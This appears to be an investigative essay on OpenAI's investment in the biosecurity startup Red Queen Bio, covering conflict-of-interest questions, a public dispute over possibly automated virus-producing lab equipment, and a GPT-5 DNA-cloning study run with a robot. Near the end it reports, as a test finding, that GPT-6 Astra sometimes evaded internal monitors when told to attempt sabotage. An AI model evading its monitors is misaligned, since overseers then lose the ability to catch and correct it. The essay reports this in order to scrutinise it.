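Helion is the obvious comparison, though it involved far larger sums. Altman owned about a third of the company and proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into a round valuing it at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. On those figures, his stake would have gained about $9 billion on paper. If he owned as much as 10 percent of HelixNano, which would be a lot for an early individual backer, the hypothetical $60 million valuation would give him Red Queen Bio shares worth $3.6 million. Forbes put his net worth at $4 billion, so it is hard to believe that he needed the money he might make from OpenAI's investment in Red Queen Bio.

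However, Helion's fundraising does show how much a big investor can affect the price. After OpenAI declined to invest, Helion cut its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, Business Today reported. That is less than half the valuation Altman had proposed. OpenAI still added to the value of Altman's holding by signing an agreement that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, which Helion has cited to prospective investors.

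Disclosure was better for Red Queen Bio, since the shareholdings were public from the start, while details of the Helion proposal came out through the press. But there is evidence that OpenAI seriously reviewed the Helion proposal. Altman wanted the investment, employees who examined it doubted the technology, and OpenAI did not invest. No comparable evidence is public for Red Queen Bio. OpenAI has said only that the directors and the compliance officer approved the deal, though they may have questioned the price and the science just as hard.

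## The objection to the laboratory work and its secrecy

On 15 November 2025, two days after the launch, the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin wrote on X that a startup funded by OpenAI, and working with it, might have equipment that could print any RNA sequence, possibly including viruses that infect people. He added that the equipment might be online or managed by AI systems. He asked whether people trusted OpenAI with access to it, and said he wasn't sure what to hope for except government intervention. The post got nearly half a million views.

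Rajaniemi responded within days, but according to Samin he did not answer the questions Samin had put to the company several times. In general terms, they were:

- whether Red Queen Bio has equipment that can produce viruses, whether it is automating that equipment, and whether it will produce any viruses;
- whether it will design new viruses, for countermeasures or anything else, and use AI to do so;
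- whether OpenAI or its models will have access to the equipment, or to software for developing viruses.

### What Samin asserted and what he inferred

OpenAI's funding and its work with the company were already public. Samin added the claim that Red Queen Bio automates the development of viruses and the related laboratory equipment, which he stated as fact in a later forum post. He said he had learned of the company at the start of November, before its launch, and had checked his X post with people who knew the company well. He didn't name them, so outsiders can't judge how much they knew.

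His more frightening claims, about equipment being online or under AI control, were inferences that he qualified with the word "potentially". He said it was unclear whether the company did any gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties and in its disputed form makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Readers could easily miss these qualifications, because the X post also called automated virus-producing equipment insane.

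Samin had mentioned phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, but the company denied working on them. He said people close to the company had publicly confirmed that its equipment could produce viruses, but had added that such equipment is normal in a biology laboratory and not too expensive. If many laboratories have it, outsiders can learn very little about what Red Queen Bio does from the fact that it owns some.

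Automation is a better reason for concern. In an ordinary laboratory, a scientist reads the instructions before carrying them out and can refuse or ask a colleague. If a model writes the instructions and a robot follows them, nobody has to read them unless the company builds in a check. Samin's position was much more moderate than his X post suggested. He said he could see a case for responsible gain-of-function work to develop vaccines and antibodies if the company was extremely open about it, had strong laboratory and computer security, and limited what AI models could operate automatically.

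### The replies from Rajaniemi and forum readers

Rajaniemi called the post inaccurate. He said the company uses AI to generate countermeasures and runs its reinforcement loops in "safe model systems", which help train a defensive AI whose skills should carry over to human threats. He said the founders had concluded before starting the company that they could do this without increasing the risk, "with certain boundaries in place". He added that they too were very concerned about AI systems directly controlling automated laboratories and DNA synthesis in the future.

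He did not describe the boundaries or the model systems. A safe model system is generally a harmless stand-in for a dangerous organism, such as a pseudovirus that can enter a cell but can't produce infectious offspring. OpenAI used measurements from academics' pseudovirus experiments to test its own model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model it released in September. Pseudoviruses of this kind can't start an outbreak, so Rajaniemi has a good answer to concerns about a leak if Red Queen Bio uses only similar systems.

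Keeping the experiments harmless is a weaker answer to the worry about AI, because a model can still learn something dangerous from them. Rajaniemi's own plan relies on lessons carrying over from safe systems to human threats. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in the Astra card. In one of its tests, models predict how a virus that infects bacteria will mutate, and OpenAI says more advanced versions of that skill could be relevant to designing pathogens. Similarly, an AI trained to find antibodies that a virus can't escape may learn a good deal about how viruses escape. How much this matters depends on who can use the trained model, and Rajaniemi did not say who that would be.

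Several readers of the forums where Samin reposted his complaint defended Red Queen Bio. One said that the charge rested on an unsourced rumour and speculation, that companies need not answer every charge of that kind, and that Samin was persisting with a hunch. The criticism of his evidence is fair, but the company could have answered most of his questions with a yes or a no, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

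Others complained that Samin had left out the company's defensive purpose. One of them was far more willing to accept dual-use research from people trying to reduce biological risk than from people who ignore it. Samin explained that his X post had quoted the launch announcement, which readers of the forum version couldn't see, and he added the quotation there. The omission mattered because it made a biodefence company look as if it were making viruses recklessly, although a defensive purpose doesn't make a laboratory secure.

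One reader argued that Samin was penalising the founders for speaking openly. HelixNano could have kept quiet about what its work with OpenAI suggested about AI-designed viruses, and perhaps nobody would have noticed. Instead the founders started a company to deal with the danger, announced it, and were attacked for not answering every question on X. The reader added that treating openness this way gives the next company a reason to say less. Another reader thought it reasonable not to engage seriously with a hostile stranger, and did not see the company's defensive public relations as significant evidence of wrongdoing. Samin replied that the company had engaged, in a number of comments, but had avoided the main questions.

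The readers are right that silence is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Red Queen Bio should still expect harder questions than an ordinary biotech startup gets, and it should probably have the answers ready. It is a public benefit corporation, it wants policymakers to help create a market for its products, and its case for defensive co-scaling starts from how dangerous AI-designed viruses could be.

### The company's stated limits

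By September 2026 the company had made a clearer commitment. Constantin reported that Red Queen Bio says it does no dangerous gain-of-function research and neither creates nor isolates dangerous pathogens. If that is true, it answers Samin's most important question, which is whether the company will produce viruses that could seriously harm people.

Red Queen Bio may be using the phrase "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the same sense as a US executive order of May 2025, though Constantin doesn't say so. The order defines it as work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern*, guidance from Stanford's health and safety office. The order covers only work that could have significant consequences for society. If Red Queen Bio is using the phrase in that sense, it could still make or alter harmless viruses.

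The commitment also covers only physical work, so it leaves open whether the company designs new viruses on a computer. To prepare countermeasures to threats nobody has built yet, the company needs some idea of what those threats would look like. It might get that from known viruses and their likely mutations, without designing a complete new virus, but it has not said which approach it takes. The commitment doesn't cover automation or OpenAI's access either, and no source shows that an outside body has checked whether the company keeps to it.

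### The GPT-5 cloning study and the robot

The first detailed evidence about automation came a month after Samin's post, when OpenAI published *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* on 16 December 2025. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio had jointly tested whether GPT-5 could improve a laboratory procedure. The paper is presumably the publication Rajaniemi promised at the launch, when he said that models had invented new laboratory methods.

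The procedure was DNA cloning, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put the result into bacteria, which copy it. The team used a harmless system built around a gene for a fluorescent protein. GPT-5 proposed a batch of changes, scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and GPT-5 used the best ones to propose the next batch. The scientists gave no guidance beyond clarifying questions, so that any good ideas would come from the model.

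The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA. The team confirmed this in three independent experiments.

Most of that gain came from a single round of suggestions. GPT-5 had five rounds of feedback on the step that joins the DNA, covering 44 reactions, and improved it 2.6-fold. For the step in which bacteria take up the DNA, it proposed one set of 13 versions, and the best gave a 36-fold improvement. The study is therefore better evidence that GPT-5 could suggest a useful change than that it could keep learning from laboratory results. OpenAI partly blamed the fixed instructions, which led the model to keep proposing new ideas instead of refining good ones.

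OpenAI also acknowledged that many of the promising reactions had smaller effects when retested, which is unsurprising because the first screen had measured each one only once. It said the gains were specific to this set-up, and it did not expect the new joining method to compete with the standard one for most purposes.

Red Queen Bio also worked with a company called Robot on Rails to build a robot that carries out a cloning procedure written in plain English. A language model turns the text into actions, a vision system finds the equipment, and a planner works out the movements. The team gave the robot the standard procedure and the best GPT-5 version from the first round. The GPT-5 version did 2.13 times as well as the standard one when the robot ran both, and 2.39 times as well when people did. The robot's results showed which procedure was better, but it got only about a tenth as many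 colonies of bacteria as people did.

This partly answers Samin's question about automation. By December 2025 Red Queen Bio was automating some laboratory work, and a language model was translating instructions for the robot. This is in slight tension with the concern Rajaniemi had expressed a month earlier about AI directly controlling automated laboratories, but the two are compatible, because the robot was doing harmless cloning, the researchers gave it the procedures to run, and human scientists did the laboratory work behind the 79-fold result. Nothing in the study involved producing a virus that infects people. But the team had built rough versions of the main parts of a laboratory that runs without people, with one model proposing experiments and a robot able to perform them.

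A year later, the study is a poor guide to what the company can automate, because GPT-5 is far weaker than current models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI for biological risks, now includes writing code to operate a laboratory robot in its tests of multi-step work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, performed strongly across those tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It is not public how much of Red Queen Bio's antibody work is now done by robots, or whether an AI system can start an experiment there without a person's approval.

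Supervising the models may also have become harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to attempt certain kinds of sabotage, although overall it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Samin's demand for firm limits on what AI can operate automatically looks more reasonable now than when he made it.

### Can a part-owned company test its investor's models?

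The cloning study raises a separate problem of independence, because Red Queen Bio helped measure a potentially dangerous ability in its lead investor's model. OpenAI wrote that it evaluated the model's behaviour partly to inform its biosecurity risk assessments and safeguards. Eroshenko, Red Queen Bio's chief executive, is the first of the study's nine listed authors.

In the study, OpenAI did not disclose its seed investment in Red Queen Bio or its leaders' personal shareholdings. It described the company only as "a biosecurity start-up" and listed the authors without their employers. OpenAI was hardly hiding the investment, which it had announced a month earlier. But one sentence would have been enough to disclose it, and scientific journals generally ask authors to declare such ties because most readers won't look them up.

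There are good practical reasons for working this closely. A laboratory evaluation needs equipment, biologists who know the procedure, and plenty of time with the model. Outside evaluators often get little time. SecureBio had access to its test versions of GPT-5.5 only from 2 to 9 April 2026. In the cloning study, each experimental cycle took one or two days, so five rounds would have taken five to ten days, not counting any retesting or work with the robot. A partner that already knows the model and the researchers can also start sooner.

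However, none of this requires OpenAI to own shares in its partner. OpenAI has also worked with the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory to study AI's role in laboratories, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. OpenAI will also give credits and model access to the British biosecurity lab that Stan described, which will remain an independent nonprofit.

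OpenAI's part-ownership of Red Queen Bio gives the company extra reasons to please OpenAI, which might invest again and whose name helps attract other investors. Even if nobody faked data, this could affect which experiments the researchers choose, when they stop, or which result they put in the headline.

The direction of any bias is less obvious. OpenAI benefits commercially when its models look good at biology, but a model that looks dangerous needs costlier safeguards. Red Queen Bio's pitch is more convincing if AI looks powerful. In this study the incentives probably favoured exaggeration, and they would be expected to produce roughly the kind of headline figure reported, 79, which comes mostly from a change OpenAI itself called "unexpectedly simple". The underlying numbers are probably sound, since the team counted colonies, checked the DNA by sequencing, and reported the robot's poor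 yields.

A finding from Red Queen Bio that an OpenAI model was safe would be harder to accept. SecureBio, by comparison, took OpenAI's suggestions on how to bring out a model's full abilities, but says that it kept control of its methods and aims to follow published guidelines for independent assessments. It still relies on OpenAI for early access, so it isn't free from pressure. Yet it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. Reporting a similarly unflattering result about an OpenAI model would make Red Queen Bio much more credible as an evaluator.

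So far, OpenAI does not appear to rely on Red Queen Bio when deciding whether a model is safe to release. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed outside biology evaluations by SecureBio and by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. OpenAI can't own shares in either, because SecureBio is a nonprofit and CAISI is a government body. In the biology section of the Astra card, OpenAI named SecureBio as the outside evaluator and credited tests or data to Gryphon Scientific, FutureHouse, Dyno Therapeutics and Velocity Bio. OpenAI did not mention Red Queen Bio in that section or in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers its specialist biology model.

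OpenAI does not name the "industry experts" who helped it design and run some of the tests in the Rosalind card, or the source of the proprietary data used in one of them. In that test, models have to link changes in a laboratory procedure to the results. The cloning study produced this kind of data, so Red Queen Bio could conceivably have supplied it, but no source says that it did, and many other laboratories could have. The test measures how useful the model is to scientists, and OpenAI did not include it among the evaluations it used to judge biological risk.
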